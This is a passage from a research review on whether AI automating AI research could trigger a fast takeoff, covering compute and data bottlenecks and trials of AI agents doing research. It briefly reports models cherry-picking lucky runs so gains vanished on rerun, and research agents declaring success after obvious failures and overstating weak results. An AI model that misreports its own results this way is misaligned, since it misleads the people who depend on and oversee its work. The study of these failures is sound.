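For comparison, they looked at Anthropic's models from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies from the start of that period hadn't clearly shown that AI helped engineers, but Anthropic's engineers later reported a fourfold increase in productivity. If their productivity quadrupled over 16 points, each point raised it by about 9 percent.

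However, research effort depends on chips for experiments as well as productivity at human tasks. If labour has a weight of one third, as in Ho and Whitfill's calculation, making staff four times as productive raises research effort by only about 60 percent, or roughly 3 percent per ECI point. A smaller productivity gain would lower these figures further.

But the 9 percent is an average over the whole period, and the latest models may have added more. Suppose that productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four. The average would still be 9 percent, but each of the last four points would have added about 19 percent. That rate would exceed the threshold if all the gain carried over into research effort.

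They also describe a way to estimate the gain per point without asking engineers. Better models are partly a substitute for more copies of existing ones, and work from 2023 implies that one ECI point is worth about 15 to 30 percent more copies. Multiplying that by the share of research spending that goes on running AI gives the gain in research effort. For that gain to reach 15 percent, running AI would have to make up at least half of research spending. Companies haven't published this share, and the 2023 figures are out of date.

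### Which inputs are weakest

The threshold is sensitive to the growth of algorithmic efficiency, for which Cunningham and colleagues use a figure of threefold a year. Other estimates they list range from 2.5-fold for the largest training runs to tenfold, which they take from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The estimates differ partly because the lower ones cover only pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, while the tenfold figure includes later stages. They are also uncertain because companies have published little about the compute used to train models since 2024.

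The table shows what each value would imply if the other inputs stayed the same.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | *r* with Ho and Whitfill's inputs | The same with compute fixed | ECI threshold in Cunningham's calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.80 | 0.26 | 18 percent |
| 3-fold | 0.96 | 0.32 | 15 percent |
| 3.5-fold | 1.09 | 0.36 | 13 percent |
| 10-fold | 2.00 | 0.66 | 7 percent |

If efficiency grew tenfold a year, the 9 percent estimate would pass the threshold, so the conclusion that current feedback is too weak depends heavily on using the lower growth rate. With experimental compute fixed in Ho and Whitfill's calculation, however, efficiency would have to grow about 33-fold a year to pass the threshold.

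The tenfold row may overstate *r*, because research input has probably grown faster too. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had increased 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues left this out because they thought running AI still accounted for little of the spending, but it could have a large effect. If running AI made up 5 percent of spending and grew at that pace for a year, *r* would fall from 1 to about 0.7, and the threshold would rise to about 21 percent. The 5 percent is invented, but the example shows why data on this spending would be useful.

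An error in staff growth would matter less. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that staff tripled, the top of a range that starts at doubling. If staff only doubled and made up a third of spending, *r* would be about 1.14 and the threshold about 13 percent.

The elasticity of 6.5 could be too high for a software intelligence explosion. It assumes that better algorithms help as much as a larger training run, whatever the size of the run. Gundlach and colleagues, cited in Cunningham's paper, found that efficiency had improved faster for large runs than for small ones. Some past advances may therefore have depended on growing compute, and similar research on a fixed stock of chips might improve capability less, which would raise the threshold. But researchers may have focused on methods for large runs because they expected more chips, and might find better methods for smaller runs if they had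 to.

### Why the estimates differ so much

Some of the apparent disagreement comes from using "above 1" and "below 1" for different quantities. Cunningham and colleagues cite both Erdil and Forethought as evidence that AI software doesn't meet the condition for self-sustaining acceleration, while Forethought argues that *r* is above 1. These claims are compatible. In Erdil's estimates for computer vision, the median β is 0.99, so with a fixed number of researchers, a 1 percent gain in efficiency raises the rate of improvement by about 0.01 percent. The median λ is 1.41, so if the number of AI researchers also rises by 1 percent, the rate of improvement rises by a further 1.41 percent, for a total above 1 percent.

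Those exponents are doubtful. A λ of 1.41 means doubling the number of researchers makes progress more than twice as fast, which Ho and Whitfill consider unrealistic. The 90 percent interval for λ runs from 0.3 to 6. Ho and Whitfill hope that *r*, the ratio of λ to β, is more reliable than either exponent, but the speed of a takeoff depends on both.

The remaining disagreement comes mostly from how people measure research input. A count of authors or papers leaves out the growth of experimental compute, which could make estimates of research input growth too low and estimates of *r* too high. A measure based on OpenAI's staff and compute includes that growth but leaves out everyone outside the company, whose research also contributes to language models. For example, language models use residual connections, a way of linking the layers of a neural network that came largely from computer vision.

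Ho and Whitfill think research input probably grows more slowly in universities than in companies, so including university research would raise *r*. If outside research contributed half of the useful input and grew at a rate of 0.4, average input growth would fall from 1.15 to about 0.78, and *r* would rise from 0.96 to 1.4, the same as Erdil's estimate for vision. The assumed share and growth rate are invented, and outside ideas may matter less if few of them work in the largest models. Still, influence from other fields could explain the whole gap between the two estimates.

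The estimates for language models also assume that algorithmic efficiency has improved at a constant rate. The naive method underestimates *r* if progress has been speeding up, and overestimates it if progress has been slowing down, as in the chess model. Ho and Whitfill think the evidence for constant progress is weak, and suggest that progress may have sped up with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

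Efficiency may also be the wrong measure of output, since it reflects how many copies of an AI you can run, not how intelligent they are. Ho and Whitfill point out that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2 might achieve little. Running a more intelligent AI could be far more productive for research than using the same computing power to run extra copies, which would raise the effective *r*. But intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than efficiency, which would lower *r* if research output is also measured by intelligence.

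None of these problems justifies confidence that *r* is above or below 1. For language models, a value near 1 is a reasonable starting point, though the true value could plausibly be twice as high. Holding experimental compute fixed divides *r* by three in Ho and Whitfill's calculation, which is a larger effect than most of the measurement problems have. Finding out how much AI researchers could achieve without more chips would therefore help more than better counts of researchers.

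## Evidence on whether compute and data would hold progress back

A million AI researchers would still need chips to test their ideas. People can rarely work out on paper whether a new training method will help, so they have to train a model with it to find out. Better researchers would waste fewer experiments, but only up to a point. As ideas get harder to find, each one takes more experiments, so on a fixed stock of chips progress eventually slows however many researchers there are. Tom Davidson, who argues against this objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), still considers it the best one.

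### A ceiling on the speed of research

Economists describe bottlenecks like this with a formula called the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function. Applied to AI research, it is

pace of progress = [*αK*^ρ + (1 − *α*)*L*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here *K* is experimental compute and *L* is research labour, and both equal 1 today. The weight *α* (alpha) measures how much compute matters, and *ρ* (rho) measures how easily one input can replace the other. When *ρ* is 0, the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas form from the previous section, in which extra labour always helps. When *ρ* is negative, extra labour helps less and less, and the pace has a ceiling.

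Economists usually report the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which equals 1/(1 − ρ). An Epoch AI post that Davidson quotes uses an estimate of about 0.7 for American manufacturing, by Oberfield and Raval, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. With equal weights and compute fixed at 1, ten times as much labour gives a pace of

[0.5 + 0.5 × 10^(−0.4)]^(−2.5) ≈ 2.4

As labour grows without limit, its term shrinks to zero and the pace approaches 0.5^(−2.5), so even infinitely many researchers would make progress only about 5.7 times faster. The table gives the pace for other values of ρ, again with equal weights.

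| ρ | σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | A million times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | no limit |

With ten times the labour, the pace is between 1.8 and 3.2 in every row. Data from a period when AI has multiplied research labour only tenfold would therefore be of little use in determining whether the ceiling is 6 or 1,000.

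The ceiling also depends on the weights. If compute has a weight of two thirds, as in Ho and Whitfill's calculation from OpenAI's spending, the ceiling falls from 5.7 to 2.8 when ρ is −0.4, and from 32 to 7.6 when ρ is −0.2.

### Why factories may be a poor guide

Davidson gives several reasons to expect weaker bottlenecks in AI research than in manufacturing. The economic estimates come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed by about a factor of two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by a factor of thousands or more. Estimates of ρ are also higher in studies over longer periods, perhaps because firms reorganise to use whichever input is plentiful. A factory might take years to do that, but fast AI researchers might take days or weeks.

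The factory estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that a company would progress six times faster if all its researchers were as good as its best one instead of its median one.

Davidson also finds the low ceilings implausible. At a ρ of −0.4, even trillions of superintelligent researchers couldn't make progress ten times faster. Yet they could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early and improve every part of the training process, while a washing-machine factory has few comparable options. They could also look for improvements that need little compute, and only one such route would have to work. This argument relies on his judgement and his conversations with researchers, and he accepts that a sceptic could still believe in a low ceiling.

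A more technical argument is that better algorithms let researchers run more experiments on the same chips. If training becomes twice as efficient, they can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. A sceptic could answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs are informative. But Davidson points out that the largest runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of such experiments has fallen over the past ten years without algorithmic progress slowing down. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the number of researchers grew rapidly over the same period and, as explained below, the growth of training runs may itself have produced much of the measured progress.

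Davidson concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. He sees a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute (compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) will grow 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware. Anson Ho of Epoch AI expects strong compute bottlenecks, but his estimate of about 15 percent for a software gain of that size in a year is still within Davidson's range.

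### What AI companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ for AI research itself. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to staff. Companies should have responded by buying far more compute per employee if they can easily use it in place of people, but the ratio should have barely changed if they need the two in fixed proportions.

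In Whitfill and Wu's equation, doubling the price of labour relative to compute multiplies compute per employee by 2^σ. Compute per employee therefore quadruples if σ is 2 and rises by 41 percent if σ is 0.5. A software intelligence explosion is plausible if σ is above 1. If σ is below 1, compute eventually limits research, and an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as algorithms improve. But if ideas did get easier to find, a fixed team of humans could also set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

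Their estimate of σ was 2.58 when they used the amount of research compute. When they instead used the number of frontier-sized experiments a company could run, which is research compute divided by training compute, the estimate was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

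The same history can produce both results. Compute got cheaper and companies bought much more of it, which looks like substituting compute for researchers. But training runs grew so quickly that the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, as they would if they needed such experiments.

The data can't show which version is right. Companies rarely publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This implies that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that the assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong. Their staff numbers also include people who don't do research, and many of their wage figures are estimates from sources such as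 job advertisements.

Even the estimate of 2.58 fell to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently. They call the result qualitatively similar, although it is below 1 rather than above it. In practice, a σ of 0.89 would hardly restrain a takeoff, since with equal weights it implies a ceiling of more than 300 times today's pace.

A more important question is whether useful experiments must grow along with the largest training runs. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concludes from the limited data that a software-driven intelligence explosion isn't possible if experiments must grow this way, and that nobody yet knows whether they must.

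A company could get more chips for experiments by taking them from training. If research compute is a third of training compute, stopping all training would quadruple research compute, but the company could do this only once. It would also need some of those chips to run the AI researchers.

### Improvements that depend on scale

Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that the compute needed to train a language model to a given standard fell 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace this gain to particular inventions. They replaced modern parts of a small Transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, with older ones. The replaced parts included the optimiser, which adjusts the network during training, and the method for keeping track of word order.

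Together, all the changes, including the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so combining gains measured one at a time can exaggerate progress.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). The Transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as they raised the performance target. Extending that trend to 2023 training budgets gives a 352-fold advantage.

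One other improvement also depended on scale. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind published the Chinchilla rule, a better way to divide compute between a larger model and more training data. It replaced the Kaplan rule and gave a 3.7-fold gain at 2023 budgets, while the remaining improvements together gave a 2.6-fold gain. The total is about 3,360-fold, or 11.7 doublings, of which the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for 10.3. For very small training runs, the decade's total gain may have been only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from better hardware.

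Much of what looks like steady invention may therefore be a few inventions that became more useful as companies bought more chips. The Transformer's advantage was about 77-fold at 2017 budgets, so larger budgets alone increased it at least fourfold by 2023. These gains would end if training compute stopped growing. A new design as good as the Transformer would still help immediately on existing chips, but only if researchers could recognise its advantage.

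The two improvements differ in how easily small experiments could have revealed them. The Transformer was already well ahead in the smallest tests, although they understated its value. The Kaplan and Chinchilla rules performed about equally well at the sizes the Kaplan researchers had tested, and the difference appeared only in larger runs. Epoch AI also mentions Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and has described many ideas that looked good at small scale and then failed at large scale. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* calls this issue central to the debate about a software intelligence explosion.

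The effect on takeoff could be large. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) acknowledges that if algorithms would improve only half as fast with training compute held constant, the estimate of *r* would halve. The estimate for computer vision would fall from 1.4 to 0.7, and progress would slow instead of accelerating.

Researchers may have favoured methods whose benefits grow with scale only because they expected more chips. The training budgets of notable models grew about fourfold a year, which made such methods more useful than ones that saved the same fraction of compute at every size. Ho doubts that methods suited to a fixed stock of chips would be easy to find, because if they were, people would probably have found them already. University researchers with small budgets have long had good reason to look for them. But much better AI researchers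 might still find them.

The finding about scale is uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their trends about 100,000-fold beyond their largest LSTM runs, so a small error in the slope would greatly change the result. Researchers have also spent far more effort learning to train large Transformers than large LSTMs, and better training settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap. The study stops in 2023, before the rise of reasoning models.

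### Better data or better algorithms

Gundlach and colleagues didn't run experiments on training data, which may have contributed more to AI progress than algorithms. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). He pointed out that Alibaba's Qwen3 performs far better than Meta's earlier Llama 2, although their designs are almost the same. He attributed this mainly to Qwen3's larger and better-targeted training data, which included huge amounts of artificially generated mathematics and code, while Llama 2's data was mostly ordinary web pages. Millidge admitted that he had no detailed evidence and proposed testing the idea by training old and new model designs on old and new data with the same amount of compute.

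For *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one published model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on different combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At their largest budget, better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Using both reduced it by a factor of about 15, much less than the 44 we would expect if the two gains multiplied.

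The largest budget in the test was less than a thousandth of the 2023 budget that Gundlach and colleagues used. Small models probably benefit more from carefully chosen data because they have little room for anything else. The test also missed much of the value of better model designs, which often made it possible to train on far more chips without training breaking down. Most of the datasets were different selections from the same collection of web pages, so the gains from better selection will eventually run out.

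If data did drive most progress, the consequences for takeoff depend on how people improved the data. AI companies pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions and worked answers, and automated researchers couldn't easily speed those people up. Millidge took the need for so much handmade data as a reason to expect AGI somewhat later. But Ryan Greenblatt, whom Patel and Han cite, noted that many past improvements came from choices that automated researchers could test by trial and error. Epoch AI suggests that better simulated tasks for AI to practise on might even be enough for a software intelligence explosion.

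Forethought expects data problems to slow an intelligence explosion without stopping it. Once AI surpasses human work, that work is no longer useful training data, and AI has to construct better examples itself. AI would also have to learn new research methods without the millions of human-written explanations and programs from which it learned the old ones. Forethought would be surprised if these problems more than doubled the length of an explosion.

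Forethought argues that data problems would make every step harder by about the same amount. If each step takes four-fifths as long as the one before, that remains true even if data problems make every step 50 percent longer. The argument holds only if the slowdown factor stays constant. If it grew by 25 percent with every step, the steps would stop getting shorter. Forethought has no direct measurements of this, though it notes that the best training data in many areas is already close to the level of top human experts. If progress in those areas hasn't slowed, the slowdown factor is probably small.

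A shortage of data could also delay the start of a takeoff. AI systems have plenty of code to learn from but little record of how good researchers choose what to study. Forethought accepts that collecting such data might significantly delay the automation of AI research.

The paper argues that other work would follow quickly once AI learned as efficiently as people do. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, AI would have over 300 years of experience to learn from. But companies might refuse to share those recordings, because their know-how often protects them from competitors.

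### The length of a training run

Part of the delay in each of Burtsev's development cycles comes from training a new model. If, for illustration, a training run used all of a company's chips for three months, the company could train at most four new models a year.

A company in a hurry could train new models more often by shortening its training runs and accepting a smaller gain from each. If its researchers made training ten times as efficient, a nine-day run could match the old 90-day run, and a one-month run would be equivalent to about 3.3 of the old runs. Training time would therefore limit the takeoff less as algorithms improved, provided that short runs were enough to produce better AI researchers.

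Companies can also improve a model without retraining it from scratch. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months its gains came entirely from post-training, the further training that follows the long initial training run. So a new generation of AI researchers doesn't have to wait for a new base model. But OpenAI kept increasing its post-training compute during those months, so its progress doesn't show how much it could have improved its models with a fixed stock of chips.

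### Experiments that would test the bottlenecks

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have learned most of what they can from existing data and should now run experiments. One proposal is to give research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much they improve their algorithms. If compute has a weight of two thirds, doubling a team's budget should speed up its progress by about 59 percent.

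If the improvement were only 10 percent, compute's weight would be about 0.14. With that weight and experimental compute fixed, Ho and Whitfill's calculation gives about 1.04, just above the threshold for acceleration, instead of 0.32. A fairly small trial could therefore change the conclusion.

Doubling budgets would provide little evidence about a distant ceiling, though. To imitate a world with abundant AI labour, the trial would have to give some teams very little compute per researcher. With equal weights, a team with a hundredth of its usual compute would work at about 10 percent of its usual pace if ρ is 0, but only 4 percent if ρ is −0.4. Human teams might need time to adapt to such tight budgets, so a short trial could exaggerate the bottleneck. Whitfill and Wu said in 2025 that they planned randomised trials to measure σ.

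Another proposal is to test whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. If they usually do, researchers could run perhaps a thousand useful experiments with the compute for one full-sized run, but no more than that unless AI also got better at drawing conclusions from still smaller runs. If the methods often fail in large runs, many AI researchers would have to wait for chips. Gundlach and colleagues ran part of this test at small sizes. A full version would take as much compute as training a leading model, which few organisations could afford.

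Ho and Whitfill also want experiments that separate the effects of data from those of algorithms, as Patel and Han have since done for small models. Repeating that work with larger models would show whether careful data selection still matters for leading models. The experiments should also cover synthetic data and post-training, because most of the recent gains have come from post-training. If the largest gains needed new work from human experts, an intelligence explosion inside a data centre would be less likely. If AI could produce equally good data, a shortage of experts would no longer be a reason to expect a soft takeoff.

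## Experiments with AI systems doing AI research

The least certain step in the feedback loop is how much a more capable AI adds to research output. Researchers can test this directly by giving only some people access to AI, giving people and AI the same problem, or having AI do a whole project and asking experts to judge the result.

### Randomised trials with programmers

METR ran the best-known trial in early 2025 and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Joel Becker and three colleagues recruited 16 programmers who had worked for years on large open-source projects. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, and the researchers randomly chose which ones they could use AI on. When they used AI, they mostly chose Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, then among the best models.

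The programmers predicted that AI would cut their working time by 24 percent. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, yet after the trial the programmers still believed AI had cut their time by 20 percent. Surveys in which AI companies' staff estimate their own speed-up could be wrong in the same way. One possible reason for the slowdown is that learning a tool can take time before it saves any, according to notes that the developer conference AI Engineer published on a talk by Becker.

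METR started a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025. By February 2026 it had concluded that the results were unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had withheld some tasks for that reason. On the submitted tasks, AI cut working time by about 18 percent for programmers from the first trial and 4 percent for new recruits, but neither figure was clearly different from zero.

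When programmers withhold tasks from a trial, they can hide most of a real gain. Suppose AI halves the time needed for five out of ten equally long tasks and makes no difference to the others, a true saving of 25 percent. If programmers withhold four of the five tasks AI speeds up, the trial will show a saving of only about 8 percent. Some programmers also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to time any one task. METR thought AI was probably speeding programmers up by early 2026, but couldn't say by how much.

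Both trials studied ordinary programming. AI researchers also have to decide what to test and wait for experiments to finish, so even a precise estimate of the time saved on programming wouldn't show how much faster researchers make discoveries.

### Making training code faster

Another approach is to give AI a problem with a numerical score and see how far it gets. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test that the company repeats with every new model. The model receives code for training a small AI system and has to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

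This is a large improvement in eleven months, but it doesn't mean Anthropic can now train its models 52 times as fast. The company warns that the result depends heavily on how much the original code can be improved, and recommends using the test only to compare models with each other and with people. Code that nobody has tried to speed up may contain many easy gains, whereas a leading AI company has presumably already made most of the easy gains in its own training code.

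METR tested AI agents on code from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. People had already worked on the code for nearly two years. Volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes. According to METR (2026), AI agents had received credit for four recent records by April 2026.

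In July, METR (2026) proposed measuring an agent's ability by its *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which people and the agent would achieve the same improvement. Agents tend to do better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones. An agent with a horizon of $3,000 is therefore the better choice for someone with $1,000 to spend, but not for someone with $10,000.

To find the horizon, METR first had to estimate how much human labor it takes to reduce the training time. Two leading contributors said they had spent 142 hours on six records that together cut the time by 9.8 percent. METR combined their answers with an AI model's estimates for the other records and estimated that each 1 percent reduction took about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. This cost had stayed surprisingly stable as the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half.

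METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each, including the cost of chips, and up to five days to work. They started from a record training time of 85.56 seconds, set in March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but it disappeared when METR reran their code, because the models had picked out lucky runs. GPT-5.5 achieved a real gain of about 1 percent, and Opus 4.8 about 1.5 percent. The table shows how their horizons depend on the assumed human cost.

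| Human cost of a 1 percent gain | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 (METR's estimate) | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR's estimate of the human cost is probably too low, which would make the agents look worse than they are. It leaves out about 500 hours that one contributor had spent over the year thinking and chatting about ideas, as well as work by other researchers whose papers the contributors used. But even at $3,300, the best horizon is only slightly more than 1 percent of the roughly $250,000 that METR estimates all the human work on the contest was worth.

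The starting code already included some improvements by AI, so fewer easy gains were left for the agents. METR had also tried starting from a much older record, but discarded those runs because the models seemed to have memorized the improvements people made next. A fair starting point has to be recent enough that later improvements aren't in the models' training data, but old enough that other agents haven't already found the easy gains.

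### The apple-picking model

Even if an agent can beat a person on a budget of $1,000, running it a hundred times may add little. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares the agent to a robot that picks apples quickly but can reach only the lower branches, while a person is slower but can pick from the whole tree. Once the lower branches are bare, running the robot again achieves almost nothing.

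Let *h* be the share of the apples within the robot's reach, *x* the spending on people and *y* the spending on robots. Let *p* and *q* measure how quickly each finds apples for a given amount of money. The share of apples left on the tree is

*h* × e^(−*px* − *qy*) + (1 − *h*) × e^(−*px*)

The first term covers the low branches, where both the robot and people can pick, and the second covers the high ones, where only people can. Suppose, for example, that the robot can reach 30 percent of the apples and finds them ten times as quickly as a person for the same money (*h* = 0.3, *p* = 0.1 and *q* = 1, with spending in thousands of dollars).

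| Spending | Picked by robots alone | Picked by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 19 percent | 10 percent |
| $2,000 | 26 percent | 18 percent |
| $3,400 | 29 percent | 29 percent |
| $7,000 | 30 percent | 50 percent |

The expenditure horizon is about $3,400. With another $3,400 at that point, robots would pick less than 1 percent of the original apples, while people would pick about 21 percent. Extrapolating from the first $1,000 would greatly overestimate what the robots could do, since the second $1,000 adds only 7 percentage points and the third adds less than 3.

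It makes sense to switch to people well before the horizon, when another dollar spent on either would pick the same number of apples. This happens when spending on robots reaches

*y* = (1/*q*) × ln[*h*(*q* − *p*) / ((1 − *h*)*p*)]

or about $1,350 in the example. By then the robots have picked 22 percent of the apples, which would have cost about $2,500 with people alone. The robots are therefore worth about $1,200 to their owner, much less than the horizon suggests.

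Experiments have found this pattern since at least 2024. *RE-Bench*, by Wijk, Lin and colleagues, compared AI agents with human experts that year on seven problems in AI research engineering. The best agents scored four times as high as the experts with two hours for each attempt, but the experts scored twice as high as the agents with 32 hours in total. Those agents are long out of date, and newer ones can work usefully for much longer, but METR's results on NanoGPT were similar.

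In this model, unlike those in earlier sections, better AI doesn't permanently speed up research. Each new AI system can solve slightly harder problems than the last, so progress jumps when it arrives and then returns to the pace that people can sustain. Frequent releases could make these jumps look like smooth acceleration. A company that measured its progress just after receiving a new system might expect a speed-up that wouldn't last.

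The model still allows self-sustaining acceleration if each doubling of the time horizon (the length of task that AI can complete) helps agents produce more than one further doubling. That depends on how many undiscovered improvements each new AI model can reach, which nobody has measured.

The comparison with apples also leaves out that people's discoveries can create new easy gains. Muon, a training method that people developed on NanoGPT, cut the contest's training time by 21 percent in 2024, while two of the improvements credited to AI were worth about 1.2 and 0.9 percent. Every new method like Muon has settings for agents to tune. If major discoveries keep creating minor ones, agents could make people faster for a long time without being able to replace them.

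Cunningham and Shetty's estimates of what agents can achieve are rough. In one place they say that agents in March 2026 could find improvements worth about a week of professional work on leading algorithms, and in another they say around a month.

### Whole research projects

Most AI research has no ready-made score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on this kind of work, using research questions shared by researchers with two unpublished papers. The agent, running on Opus 4.8, tried to answer each question without seeing the original paper, and had to write a paper of its own good enough for a leading AI conference. It had six days, $3,000 for running the model, a separate budget for chips, and full access to the web. The researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the results.

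The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors clearly rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents had proposed research directions much like the authors' own, but then tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as important findings. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. Both spent less than half their budget for running the model, even though their instructions encouraged them to use the rest.

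Other AI systems reviewed the drafts dozens of times and never recommended acceptance. These reviewers found many of the faults that the human reviewers later raised, but the agents couldn't work out what to do about them and mostly added caveats.

The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Two papers are also a very small sample. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software for running the agent, and saw almost all the same failures. They plan to test newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5, so the result is best read as a measurement of models from mid-2026.

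Anonymous conference reviews have produced more favourable results for AI, but developers can submit many papers and report only the ones that succeed. Reviewing is also inconsistent. When the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, they disagreed on roughly a quarter of them. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) also reported failures. Three of its four attempts at fully automated research broke down while the agents were carrying out or evaluating the work. The fourth produced a paper accepted by a new conference that requires AI systems as first authors.

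The agents in that study also had poor judgement about experiments and declared success when they had obviously failed. By the time of Kirgis's tests, the engineering problems seemed largely solved, but the problems of judgement remained. The projects were too different to establish a trend, but if judgement is improving more slowly than engineering, people will remain a bottleneck even when AI writes all the code.

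### Choosing what to try next

Anthropic has tried to measure judgement separately. Its researchers looked through records of work with Claude on open-ended problems between January and March 2026, and found 129 moments when a person took a wrong turn. They showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked each one what to do next. Another copy of Claude was given the outcome of the session and judged whether the model's suggestion or the person's was better.

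Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51 percent of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64 percent in April 2026. The test used only moments when Anthropic's researchers had chosen badly, so it doesn't show that Mythos Preview has better judgement than they do. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher's next step was strong, the models won only about 20 percent.

The rise between models is more informative, since both were given the same test. It is about 17 more wins out of 129, so part of it could be chance. A judge from the same model family might also rate newer versions of Claude higher for their writing style. Carrying out both suggestions and comparing the results would be a stronger test, but it would take far more resources.

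Even modest gains in judgement could matter, because a research project involves a long series of such choices. But most of the failures that Kirgis and colleagues saw involved decisions about the whole project, such as when to abandon an approach and what evidence would answer the question, so choosing the next step well may not be enough to avoid them.

### AI agents in alignment research

If AI could speed up safety research as much as other AI research, a fast takeoff would be less dangerous. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes how Claude agents worked on the open question of whether a weaker AI can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents had to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers.

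Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and decided how to score it. If the two researchers worked 40 hours each, the agents had ten times as long. The agents' solution also didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells, a problem with scale that affects other small experiments too.

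A later study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, compared AI agents with a larger group of people. The agents had to retrain models to stop ten known kinds of misbehavior, including deception, flattery and complying with "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They had to improve several safety scores at once without making the model much less capable. The human group, 28 experienced researchers, had up to eight hours to devise methods for the same tests.

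The best AI methods beat the human ones. Anthropic reported that, for deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while people closed 20 percent. The methods also worked on a test the agents hadn't seen, in long simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Starting the agents with ideas from human researchers didn't improve their results.

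The comparison favoured the agents, because they could test a method, see the score and try again, while the people had to propose a method without that feedback. The result shows that easy, repeated testing is powerful when there is a good way to score the results, but not that the agents had better ideas. The study's other title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), describes the finding more exactly, because researchers already knew how to measure all ten failures.

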